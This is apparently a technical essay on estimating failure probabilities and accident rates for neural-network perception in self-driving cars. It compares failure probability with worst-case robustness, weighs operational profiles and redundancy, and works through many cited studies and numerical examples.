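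A simulator can produce the image from the scene, including the distances, but somebody still has to choose how often each scene occurs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds that the simulator must be realistic enough, cover enough scenarios and be supported by some real-world tests.

### Limits from human perception

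Hu and colleagues started with 50 image transformations to find how much change people tolerate when recognising cars. They used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to narrow the list to 45. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength, and they chose eight of the 31.

Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each transformation, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five judgements of every picture. This gave 40,000 judgements of altered pictures and 40,000 of originals in total. They then sorted the pictures by visible change and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

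The measure of visible change is one minus a standard index of how much visual information survives the alteration. Four transformations have limits for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10:

| Transformation | Limit for ImageNet | Limit for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated less change in the small CIFAR-10 pictures, so a limit measured on one kind of image doesn't apply to another. The limits also depend on the number of judgements collected, because more judgements would make smaller drops in accuracy statistically significant, which would tend to lower the limits. A driver also has longer than 200 milliseconds to look and sees the scene in motion.

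Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, none of which met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the shortfalls on CIFAR-10 were large. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

On ImageNet, most of the shortfalls were half a percentage point or less, and the test was too imprecise to judge them. A ResNet-50 scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% under Gaussian noise, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that uncertainty, a network would have to score about one point higher on noisy images than on the originals to pass, which is impossible when it already scores 99.53% on the originals.

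The experiment gives limits for the perturbation set but not how often each perturbation occurs within them. Hu and colleagues assumed that all parameter values were equally likely, and they acknowledged that this may not suit every application, since heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

### What benchmark severity levels represent

Hu and colleagues compared the severity levels of ImageNet-C and its counterpart CIFAR-10-C with the human limits. On ImageNet-C, the highest severity level exceeded the human limit for brightness but was below it for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. On CIFAR-10-C, the highest level exceeded the limit for brightness and frost but was below it for contrast and JPEG compression.

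The range tested affects how networks rank. One CIFAR-10 network ranked first of seven on the benchmark's JPEG-compressed pictures, with 99.1% accuracy. It fell to fifth, with 94.4%, when the test covered the whole range that people tolerate.

The equal weighting of the five levels also doesn't match any particular place or season. Suppose a network fails on 10%, 20%, 35%, 55% and 80% of images at the five levels of fog. The equally weighted average is 40%. But if 90% of foggy images in use are at the lowest level, 7% at the next, and 2%, 0.9% and 0.1% at the remaining three, the failure probability in fog is about 12%. ImageNet-C can't supply these weights because its fog levels have no visibility in metres that could be compared with weather records.

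### The operational profile

The operational profile is the frequency with which inputs and conditions occur in actual use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine it with failure probabilities for small regions around individual images. They divide the space of possible inputs into m small cells and calculate

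q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_m p_m,

where qᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and pᵢ is the failure probability within that cell. The steps are:

1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two known inputs with different labels, so that each cell should have only one correct label.
2. Estimate each qᵢ from a sample of inputs, by placing a small bell curve on every input and adding the curves up.
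3. Estimate each pᵢ by plain sampling or splitting.
4. Add up the products and calculate a confidence bound from the uncertainty in both estimates.

A cell takes the label of the labelled data it contains. If those labels differ, the method sets the cell's failure probability to 1. For an empty cell, the network classifies random points, and the most common answer counts as correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets, whose inputs are points in a square, and on two image datasets. The unweighted average treats all tested cells as equally likely.

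| Data | Test error | Unweighted average | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, most failures lie near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common, so weighting by the profile raises the estimate. On MNIST, the same weighting cuts the estimate by almost two thirds.

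The results for the artificial data raise a doubt about the method. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile, so the test error and the weighted sum should estimate the same quantity. For the sparse data, however, the test error is almost ten times the weighted sum. The likely cause is that the method labels empty cells by the network's own majority vote, so if the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, every wrong answer counts as correct. The two estimates agree best for the dense data, which should leave fewer cells empty. The confidence bound doesn't cover this kind of error. In the main example, the upper bound is 0.49%, well below the 1.80% error on the test data.

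The space of possible images has too many cells to test them all. Dividing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values into 250 steps, as in the main example, would give more than 10^7,366 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a network that compresses each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the profile from these. They test norm balls around images from the most probable cells. Dong and colleagues instead test a random sample of the balls and weight each result by the ball's estimated probability.

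Both versions assume that inputs within a cell are equally likely. The operational profile therefore determines how often each kind of image occurs, but the perturbations around each image come from uniform noise in a norm ball. Both papers acknowledge that real variation within a cell, such as a change in lighting, may follow a different distribution, and that a safety argument has to justify the choice of distribution.

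Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. Its network had to recognise six objects, and a mistake could bring the vehicle too close to one of them. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability. They also tested a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the average precision of this robot's network in detecting signs from 0.98 to 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable overall.

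The data for the profile need no labels, so they are easier to collect than test images. But training collections often contain similar numbers of images from each class, unlike the images a system receives in use. Dong and colleagues suggest adjusting the data using records from earlier products and expert knowledge, then updating the profile during operation. A profile can also guide the search for failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that searches that ignore the profile may waste effort on failures that rarely or never occur in use.

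### Reweighting earlier draws

If better data on the distribution arrive after a test, the tester can reweight the failing draws instead of running the network again. This works as in importance sampling, with the old distribution as the source and the new one as the target. It requires a record of the setting z and the result for every draw.

In the camera example, 10,000 uniform draws up to 30 degrees produce about 1,667 failures. Reweighting the draws for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees gives a failure probability of about 0.97%, with a relative error of 2.4%. For a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the same draws give 6 in 10 million, with a relative error of about 4%. Plain sampling from that distribution would need more than a billion draws to be as precise.

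The 0.97% is lower than the 1.2% in the first table because the normal distribution has some probability beyond 30 degrees, where the test drew nothing. Reweighting can't fill this gap, so the original test should cover a wider range than the tester expects to need. The test should also vary few parameters. Pixel noise has many, and even a small change in its distribution can leave a few draws with nearly all the weight.

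### The highest failure probability over a family

When the data don't settle on one distribution, a tester can define a family 𝓕 of plausible ones and report the highest failure probability that any of them gives:

p_𝓕(x) = the largest value of P(f(T(x, z)) ≠ y) over all distributions in 𝓕.

Distributionally robust optimisation considers the worst case over a family of distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls this family an ambiguity set. Ordinary failure probability is the special case in which the set contains a single distribution.

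The next table applies this to the camera, with all distributions cut off at 30 degrees:

| Family of tilt distributions | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 5 degrees | 6 in 10 million |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 to 6 degrees | 3 in 100,000 |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 to 10 degrees | 1.0% |
| Any in which a larger tilt in either direction is never more likely than a smaller one | 17% |
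| Any distribution | 100% |

The last family includes a distribution that always tilts the camera by 28 degrees, so its highest failure probability equals w(x), the worst-case indicator. Each family in the table contains the ones above it, so the highest failure probability never falls from one row to the next. But it reaches the worst case only if the family includes distributions that concentrate on the failures. Normal distributions centred on zero and cut off at 30 degrees never give a failure probability above 17%, however large their standard deviation.

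A more general family contains every distribution within a stated distance of a best guess. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the case where that distance is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a small distance ε, the highest average of any quantity is its average under the best guess plus ε/2 times the gap between its largest and smallest values. The worst-case distribution moves a probability of ε/2 from the smallest value to the largest.

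If a failure counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the result is p + ε/2, up to a maximum of 1. But this family is of little use for rare failures, because if the tester allows 1% of the probability to move, the result is at least 1%, whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Another option is to limit how much more likely any perturbation can become. If no probability density can rise by more than a factor of c, the failure probability is at most cp, or 1 if cp exceeds 1. With c = 1/α, this bound is the earlier formula for the conditional value at risk, so it also goes from the average to the worst case as c grows. If p is 6 in 10 million and c is 100, the bound is still only 6 in 100,000.

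A factor of 100 can be too small. Doubling the standard deviation of the tilt from 5 to 10 degrees makes a tilt of 25 degrees about 5,900 times as likely. The best guess must also give some probability to everything that could happen, because zero times any factor is still zero. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) explicitly assumes this when it bounds the probability of an event over a family of distributions.

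A family is easier to check against field data if its limits are physical. For example, suppose the standard deviation of the tilt is between 5 and 6 degrees for sound mounts and at most 20 for loose ones, and at most one mount in 1,000 is loose. With tilts still cut off at 30 degrees, the highest failure probability is about 1.2 in 10,000. Loose mounts account for three quarters of that probability, so inspecting the mounts could lower it more than further tests of the network.

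## From failures per image to harm per hour

A failure probability applies to one image, but a safety target limits how often people are harmed per hour or per kilometre of use. The failure probability doesn't directly give the rate of harm, because a camera can take over a hundred thousand pictures an hour and most wrong answers hurt nobody.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive a target from human driving. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. At 50 km/h, that is one death in five million hours. They assume that people will expect automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception errors may account for between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk. Perception errors may then cause at most 10^−8 deaths per hour under the mildest assumptions and 2 ×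 10^−10 under the strictest.

To compare a failure probability with such a limit, an engineer has to know how long failures last, whether backup systems fail at the same time, and how often a failure leads to harm.

### How long a failure lasts

At 30 frames a second, a camera captures 108,000 frames an hour. If the network's failure probability, averaged over the images in use, is one in a million, it gets about 0.11 frames wrong per hour, or about one every nine hours. Suppose harm occurs only when the network gets three frames in a row wrong.

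If each frame has its own independent perturbation, the probability of three failures in a row is 10^−18, and the rate is about 10^−13 per hour. Sensor noise is roughly independent from frame to frame, but a raindrop on the lens stays for longer. If one perturbation lasts a minute and the network fails on every frame in it, there are 60 draws per hour and the rate is 6 × 10^−5 per hour, more than 500 million times as high.

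| Each perturbation lasts | Draws per hour | Harmful failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 108,000 | 10^−13 |
| 3 frames | 36,000 | 0.036 |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 0.0036 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6 × 10^−5 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 10^−6 |

The average number of wrong frames is 0.11 per hour in every case. Harmful failures are most frequent when a perturbation lasts just long enough to do harm. Longer perturbations are rarer, but each gives more opportunity for an accident. If every harmful failure killed someone, the death rate from one-frame perturbations would meet even the strictest limit, and the rate in every other case would exceed even the most lenient one.

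Independent noise in every frame doesn't make the failures independent either, because the camera sees nearly the same scene from one frame to the next. Suppose the network fails on 1% of noise draws in one scene out of 10,000 and never fails in the others. The average failure probability is still one in a million, but the probability of three failures in a row is also one in a million in the fragile scenes. Across all scenes, three failures in a row then occur about 10^−5 times per hour, 100 million times the rate for independent failures.

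The ResNet-50 changed its label at only about 4.8% of the steps as a picture slid sideways, which shows how strong this effect can be. It misclassifies about 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. At that rate, if errors at successive steps were independent, it would switch between right and wrong at 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36%, of the steps. If the error rate on the sliding pictures is also about 24%, the correlation between errors at successive steps is at least 0.87, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always occur together.

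A misaligned camera stays misaligned until someone repairs it, so each vehicle gets only one random draw of camera alignment. If 0.1% of draws make the network fail on every frame, about 10 cars in a fleet of 10,000 fail constantly and the rest never do, so the average failure probability of 0.1% doesn't describe any individual car. Driving the same test cars for longer would not reveal the fault if none of them has it. A tester would need about 3,000 cars for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

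### Redundant networks and sensors

Engineers often add a second network or sensor so that one can compensate for the other's errors. If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

ρp(1 − p) + p².

For p = 10^−6, this is 10^−12 if the errors are independent, but about 10^−8 if the correlation is only 0.01.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations in pairs of small networks trained on handwritten letters (EMNIST) or on CIFAR-10. Networks that shared their training images had correlations of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Using separate training images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the network design or the random starting weights made almost no difference. With separate training images, each network misclassified about 10% of the letters. The formula gives a probability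 of about 6% that both are wrong, compared with 1% for independent errors.

A training penalty for shared errors brought the correlation on the letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty, with a correlation of around 0.5, gave the best combined accuracy, almost one percentage point higher than without the penalty.

Different views of the same object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were still wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. The networks were small and the pictures were simple, so these figures may not apply to real cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

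*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for redundant object detectors, the programs that locate cars and people in a picture. One is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and the other is the share that all of them get right. The combined system's reliability must lie between the two under any voting rule, because voting can't correct an error that all the detectors make.

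Sensors of different types are less likely to fail together than sensors of the same type. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses a validation method that relies on sensor errors being approximately independent. It notes that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and LiDAR, but it may cause a camera to miss a real object and LiDAR to report one that isn't there.

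This argument is plausible for weather but not for faults in the vehicle itself. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption of independence fails when software delays or corrupts the data before the system combines them, or when poor calibration shifts the positions that sensors report even though each sensor still appears healthy. A second network that uses the same misaligned camera therefore offers little protection, and a comparison with radar helps only if the system checks the alignment.

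### Which errors cause harm

A vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian has done the right thing even if the person turns out to be a cyclist. Missing a car may also be harmless if it is far away. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect perception errors to crashes by first listing the situations in which such errors are dangerous. For each situation, they multiply:

- the probability that the situation occurs;
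- the probability of a dangerous pattern of errors in that situation;
- the probability of a crash given both.

They add up the products and include an allowance for situations missing from the list. They could start with a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could inform the allowance, but only if crashes caused by people are a guide to crashes caused by automated vehicles.

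In their example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. A LiDAR detector checks for the car ten times a second, and a tracking program keeps the car's position until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash then requires another 0.48 seconds without braking, or five more frames, based on simulation and physics. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during the 55 frames of the approach. Even 18 misses can be harmless if they form two separate groups of nine.

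The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used 6.7%. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is 1.15 × 10^−5. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 frames, with a miss rate of 4.5%. Allowing for sampling error raised the rate to 11% and gave a probability of 2.06 × 10^−3. At the measured 4.5%, the probability would have been about 10^−7, so the small sample raised the bound roughly 20,000-fold. Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the final result, although they make up about 4% of the data.

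The final bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10^−7 per frame. At ten frames a second, that amounts to about one crash every 125 hours. The true rate could be much lower, because the calculation assumes that every intersection has a stopped car and that 14 misses always cause a crash.

The calculation could also be far too optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame, and suggest using a separate formula for them. If the 5.2% miss rate came entirely from cars that the detector never recognises, the probability of at least 14 misses would also be 5.2%, about 4,500 times their bound for uncrowded scenes. A car's reflective surface can also cause the same error throughout the approach, although errors caused by rain may be independent.

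In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test how the duration of missed detections affects collisions. They gave Apollo, an open-source driving system, a list of surrounding objects and removed the vehicle ahead from the list for random periods. The share of runs without a collision rose until the detection rate reached about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

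Errors of up to a few per cent in the distance to a pedestrian, or of a degree or so in direction, made little difference to safety. In one pedestrian scenario, the system failed even with perfect information, so better perception would not have helped. In another, it detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but often treated the person as a new object, so it couldn't estimate the person's speed and didn't brake. A test that counts wrong labels per frame would have found no error there.

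A lapse in detection can also cause harm after the vehicle ahead reappears. In simulated highway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames at 30 frames a second. The controller treated the returning vehicle as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors. Because the study examined deliberate attacks, its results show how harmful such lapses can be but not how often they occur.

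Whether perception contributes most of the risk also depends on how well the vehicle drives when perception works. In one case, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that the driving program fails to handle a hazard with a probability of 0.001 after a perception failure and 10^−6 after correct detection. With these values, perception failures cause most accidents only if perception misses more than about 0.1% of hazards. If the probability after correct detection is instead assumed to be 10^−5, the threshold is about 1%.

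### Why driving tests can't show very low rates

A developer could avoid all these steps by driving the vehicle and counting accidents. But the 3/n bound also applies to hours, so showing with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is below 10^−8 per hour takes 300 million hours without a death. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 1,000 hours a year would need 30 years. As with random draws, hours driven before a software change count only if the developer can also argue that the change did not make the vehicle less safe.

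*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the requirement at more than a billion hours, the amount 3.3 million cars drive in a year. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate a requirement of 1.5 trillion camera frames, even on the mildest assumptions. Labelling that many frames would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Testing two redundant systems separately would take far fewer frames if their errors were independent, because each system could have a much higher failure probability. In the mildest case, 52 million frames would be enough, but a correlation of only 0.01 raises that to 37 billion. Gottschalk and colleagues also show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as many frames as the original test.

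Ricky Butler and George Finelli had made much the same argument about life-critical software in 1993. They concluded that testing can't demonstrate the extremely low failure rates such software needs, and that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, used Bayesian statistics, which combines an assessor's prior beliefs with the test results. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. For example, after ten million hours without a death, the chance of another ten million without one would be 50%. If the true rate were 10^−8 deaths per hour, the chance would be 90%.

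An assessor who has other evidence of safety can start with more confidence, but it is hard to justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the rate is at most ε with probability θ. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one least favourable to the system. After t hours without failure, the probability that the rate is at most b, where b is higher than ε, is at least

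θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)).

With b = 10^−8 and ε = 10^−9 per hour, an assessor who starts 90% confident that the rate is at most ε needs about 83 million hours to reach 95% confidence that it is at most b. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 330 million hours, slightly more than the 3/n bound gives, and one who starts at 10% needs about 570 million. Strong earlier evidence can therefore shorten the test, but even at 90% initial confidence the fleet of 10,000 cars would need more than eight years.

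### Simulating the whole vehicle

A simulator can estimate the accident rate more directly by running the perception and driving software together. It simulates whether each error persists, disappears in the tracking program or leads to a crash, so researchers don't need a separate formula for each step.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a vehicle on a 2 km stretch of Californian highway with five others around it. They used recordings of real traffic to model the other drivers, and varied those drivers' styles and each vehicle's starting position, direction and speed. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision ever fell below a set limit.

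They used importance sampling and chose the new distribution with the cross-entropy method. The program simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous, such as the worst 1%, and shifts the distribution towards them. After repeating this many times, it draws the final sample. Under the learned distribution, the surrounding traffic boxed in the test vehicle, and the traffic behind it was 20% faster.

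For a vehicle that steered by camera, with a limit of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 runs of the method gave a probability of 5.9 × 10^−5, with a standard error of 1.8 × 10^−5. Plain sampling with the same number of runs gave 11.3 × 10^−5, with a standard error of 4.6 × 10^−5. Overall, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

These comparisons leave out the runs needed to learn the distribution. The camera test used 20,000 such runs, and importance sampling was still more efficient with them included. But in tests of a vehicle that steered mainly by LiDAR, learning took 500,000 runs and the final estimate took 100,000. At the strictest limit, plain sampling with 600,000 runs would have been more precise. Importance sampling saves more runs when the events are rarer or when developers can reuse the learned distribution.

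The result is also a probability per run, and it counts near misses as well as crashes. If the vehicle averages 15 metres per second, it completes about 27 runs an hour, so 5.9 × 10^−5 per run is about one dangerous event every 630 hours. A limit of 10^−8 per hour corresponds to about 4 × 10^−10 per run. Plain sampling would need around 270 billion runs to measure this probability to within 10%. The 43-fold saving in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* would reduce that to about six billion. Multilevel splitting, using time to collision as its score, could reduce the number further if small changes to a run usually cause small changes in that time.

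O'Kelly and colleagues varied the traffic but not the camera's alignment, the fog or the sensor noise. To include these, a simulator would have to sample the alignment once per vehicle, the fog once per trip and the noise in every frame. The tester would then need to know how long each perturbation lasts, as well as how often it occurs.

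## Which quantity a safety argument can rest on

The calculations of harm per hour all start from a failure probability. Some researchers reject this approach because they think a safety-critical network should have no failures within a stated set of conditions. Both positions depend on premises that a developer can check one at a time.

### The argument for failure probability

The argument runs as follows:

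1. A system is safe enough when its risk is acceptable.
2. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.
3. Weather, vibration and sensor noise don't seek out a network's weaknesses.
4. How often they cause a failure therefore depends on the failure probability, and not on whether a failing perturbation exists.
5. A safety argument should therefore limit the failure probability.

Webb and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They think it is almost certainly infeasible to train such a network to be perfectly robust, and they doubt that anyone could verify a network of the necessary size. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to release the car. A worst-case test can't help with that decision if every candidate network fails it, but the manufacturer can still compare the candidates' failure probabilities. Zhao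 links worst-case robustness to security and failure probability to safety.

The first premise is too simple if it means that any risk below a fixed limit is acceptable. One of the principles Zhao lists for setting limits is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is out of proportion to the benefit. If a search finds a perturbation that causes a failure, and a day of retraining would fix it, the developer may have to do so even if the failure's probability is one in a billion. The developer is still weighing risk against cost, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it gives worst-case search a role even where failure probability is the measure of safety.

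p(x) counts every wrong label equally, regardless of severity. Zhao argues that safety and reliability need the same statistics in safety-critical systems, because any failure there can lead to harm. That is reasonable for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, but less so for a car's camera, because most of its wrong labels hurt nobody. A developer can account for severity by setting a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error, such as a missed pedestrian.

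The third premise holds for fog and sensor noise, but part of the vehicle's own software can act as a search. Suppose a planning program checks ten paths for a free one, but all ten are blocked, and the perception network misses each obstacle with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one path looks free is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The planner will then choose that path, just as the worst-of-ten test picks the worst draw. The remedy is to estimate the probability that the chosen path is blocked, rather than the probability of an error on an average path.

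A large fleet meets each failure only as often as the failure's probability implies, even if its 10,000 cars each drive 1,000 hours a year and together take about 10^12 pictures. Taking that many pictures is therefore not a search for failures, and the failure probability already accounts for the size of the fleet.

The last step is to link the network to the whole vehicle. Zhao calls safety a property of the system and lists what a developer needs before a failure probability can support a safety claim. The developer must choose a measure for the system, either failures per hour if it runs continuously or the probability of failure on demand if it responds to occasional events. The developer then needs an acceptable limit, a way to translate it into a limit for the network, and a way to carry the uncertainty in the estimates through to the final claim. Zhao considers finding a rigorous method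 for this an open problem and calls for complete case studies.

### The argument for the worst case

The opposing argument starts from what kind of fault a network's error is:

1. A network's errors are design faults, because the same picture produces the same error every time.
2. Nobody knows exactly how often the conditions that trigger a fault occur, and their frequency can change.
3. Attackers can bring about those conditions on purpose.
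4. A safety argument must therefore exclude errors throughout a stated set of conditions.

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, object to the approach of Webb and colleagues on the grounds that safety-critical applications typically require a worst-case analysis and that failing inputs often occupy a negligibly small part of the input space. The second point is correct, but it supports their objection only if an attacker exists or the assumed distribution is wrong, since failures with negligible probability otherwise add negligible risk.

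The international standards bodies ISO and IEC agree with the verification researchers on the first premise. ISO/IEC (2021), in a technical report on neural network robustness, described errors on adversarial examples, pictures altered to cause a wrong answer, as "built-in malfunctions". Engineers normally treat such faults differently from worn-out parts. A spare can take over from a worn part because parts wear out at random times, but a second copy of a program fails on the same input as the first.

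A repeatable fault still has a probability of causing a failure, because the pictures that trigger it arrive unpredictably. Software engineers have estimated failure rates for deterministic programs on this basis for decades, and Littlewood and Strigini make the same assumption in their calculations.

The comparison with ordinary software also raises a problem for the worst-case side. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line, but ISO/IEC noted that a network's errors are not simple to fix and that known remedies work only to a certain degree. Treating an error as a design fault therefore gives a reason to remove it but doesn't show how.

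The second premise is sound but applies to both arguments, because uncertainty about the conditions affects both the perturbation set and the distribution. The worst-case argument has an advantage only where something physical, such as a bracket, limits the set.

Whether attackers matter depends on the use. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) consider protection against attacks crucial for self-driving cars but say it may not matter for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus spreads. A developer can state in the safety argument that robustness to attacks is not relevant to the use, as *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) does for a network that detects railway tracks. In that example, a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways has to approve the reasons. A developer who can't defend the claim needs a worst-case result or some other protection against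 attack.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats adversarial examples as signs of weaknesses in the model that matter even without an attacker. This is a good reason to investigate such errors, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is dangerous. Rossolini found that the errors located by a 20-step gradient search were unlikely to recur under random perturbations, even ones biased towards the change that caused the error.

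### A proof about some images is still a sample

Another weakness of the worst-case argument is that a certificate covers all the stated perturbations of only one picture, while a vehicle will meet pictures that nobody has tested. In the part of its robustness standard on formal proof, ISO/IEC (2023) gave the example of a network that labels a picture of a car correctly under every rotation within 5 degrees, and pointed out that this guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures.

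The developer can draw test images at random from the operational profile and certify each one. If all 3,000 images pass, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 has a failing perturbation. This method needs no perturbation distribution, but its result is still a probability and depends on how well the sample represents the images in use.

Certifying every picture as the camera takes it would avoid this, but current verifiers are too slow. Super-DeepG needed 1.9 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 picture, nearly 60 times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. Such a certificate would also show only that the predicted label is stable, not that it is correct, because the vehicle has no correct label to compare it with.

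A proof can sometimes cover all inputs at once. ISO/IEC consider this easier when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where the inputs are distances, speeds and angles. A single pixel has no such meaning, and no one can write a formula for the set of all pictures that show a pedestrian.

Cardelli and colleagues proposed another way to combine the two quantities for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Drawing a set of weights at random gives an ordinary network, and their measure is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation makes that network fail. It averages over the random weights but takes the worst case over perturbations. Under their general formula, estimating this probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 networks, and a verifier has to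 check each one. A sharper formula needs far fewer when the probability is close to zero or one. They tested the method on handwritten digits and two classes of traffic signs.

### Two networks with opposite results

A hypothetical network A fails on one in a billion perturbations of every image. A second hypothetical network, B, fails on every perturbation of 0.1% of images and never fails on the other images.

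Under random perturbations, A's mean failure probability is one in a billion and B's is one in 1,000. But every image has a perturbation that makes A fail, so A's worst-case accuracy is 0%, compared with 99.9% for B.

Case A is realistic. In the flat-boundary example, a network might fail on only one noise draw in a billion, yet changing each pixel value by about 1% of the brightness range could still make it fail. Many networks that withstand random noise well would therefore have a worst-case accuracy near zero for changes of that size.

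In a vehicle whose camera takes 108,000 pictures an hour, A gives a wrong answer about once every 9,300 hours and B about 108 times an hour. If nobody interferes with the pictures and the distribution is right, A is clearly safer unless almost all of B's errors are harmless. Changing the conditions has very different effects on the two networks:

| Conditions | Share of images on which A fails | Share on which B fails |
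|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A's failing perturbations become 1,000 times as likely | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| An attacker chooses the perturbation for one image in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| An attacker chooses the perturbation for every image | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only pictures of pedestrians count, and all of B's errors are among them | 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 |

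The attacker in the table always finds a failing perturbation if one exists. A becomes worse than B once this attacker controls more than about one image in 1,000. This count can understate the danger of a rarer attack, because the attacker can wait until an error would do the most harm.

How easily an attacker finds A's failures depends on the perturbation and on access to the network. Random search would take a billion tries per image on average, or 200 hours at the DenseNet's speed of five million an hour. An attacker with a copy of the network and control over individual pixels could probably find a failure quickly with a gradient search. An attacker who can choose the scene can defeat B without altering the picture, by staging a scene on which B always fails.

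A perturbation that lasts over many frames makes A more dangerous, but A is still less dangerous than B. Suppose the same perturbations defeat A on every image, each perturbation lasts one minute, and harm requires three wrong frames in a row. A then has 6 × 10^−8 harmful failures per hour. If every such failure killed someone, that would be six times the least strict limit derived from German road deaths. With a new independent perturbation in every frame, A's rate would be about 10^−22 per hour. B's errors last as long as the scene does. If each scene it gets wrong lasts one second, B has 3.6 harmful failures per hour, 60 million times as many as A has with one-minute perturbations.

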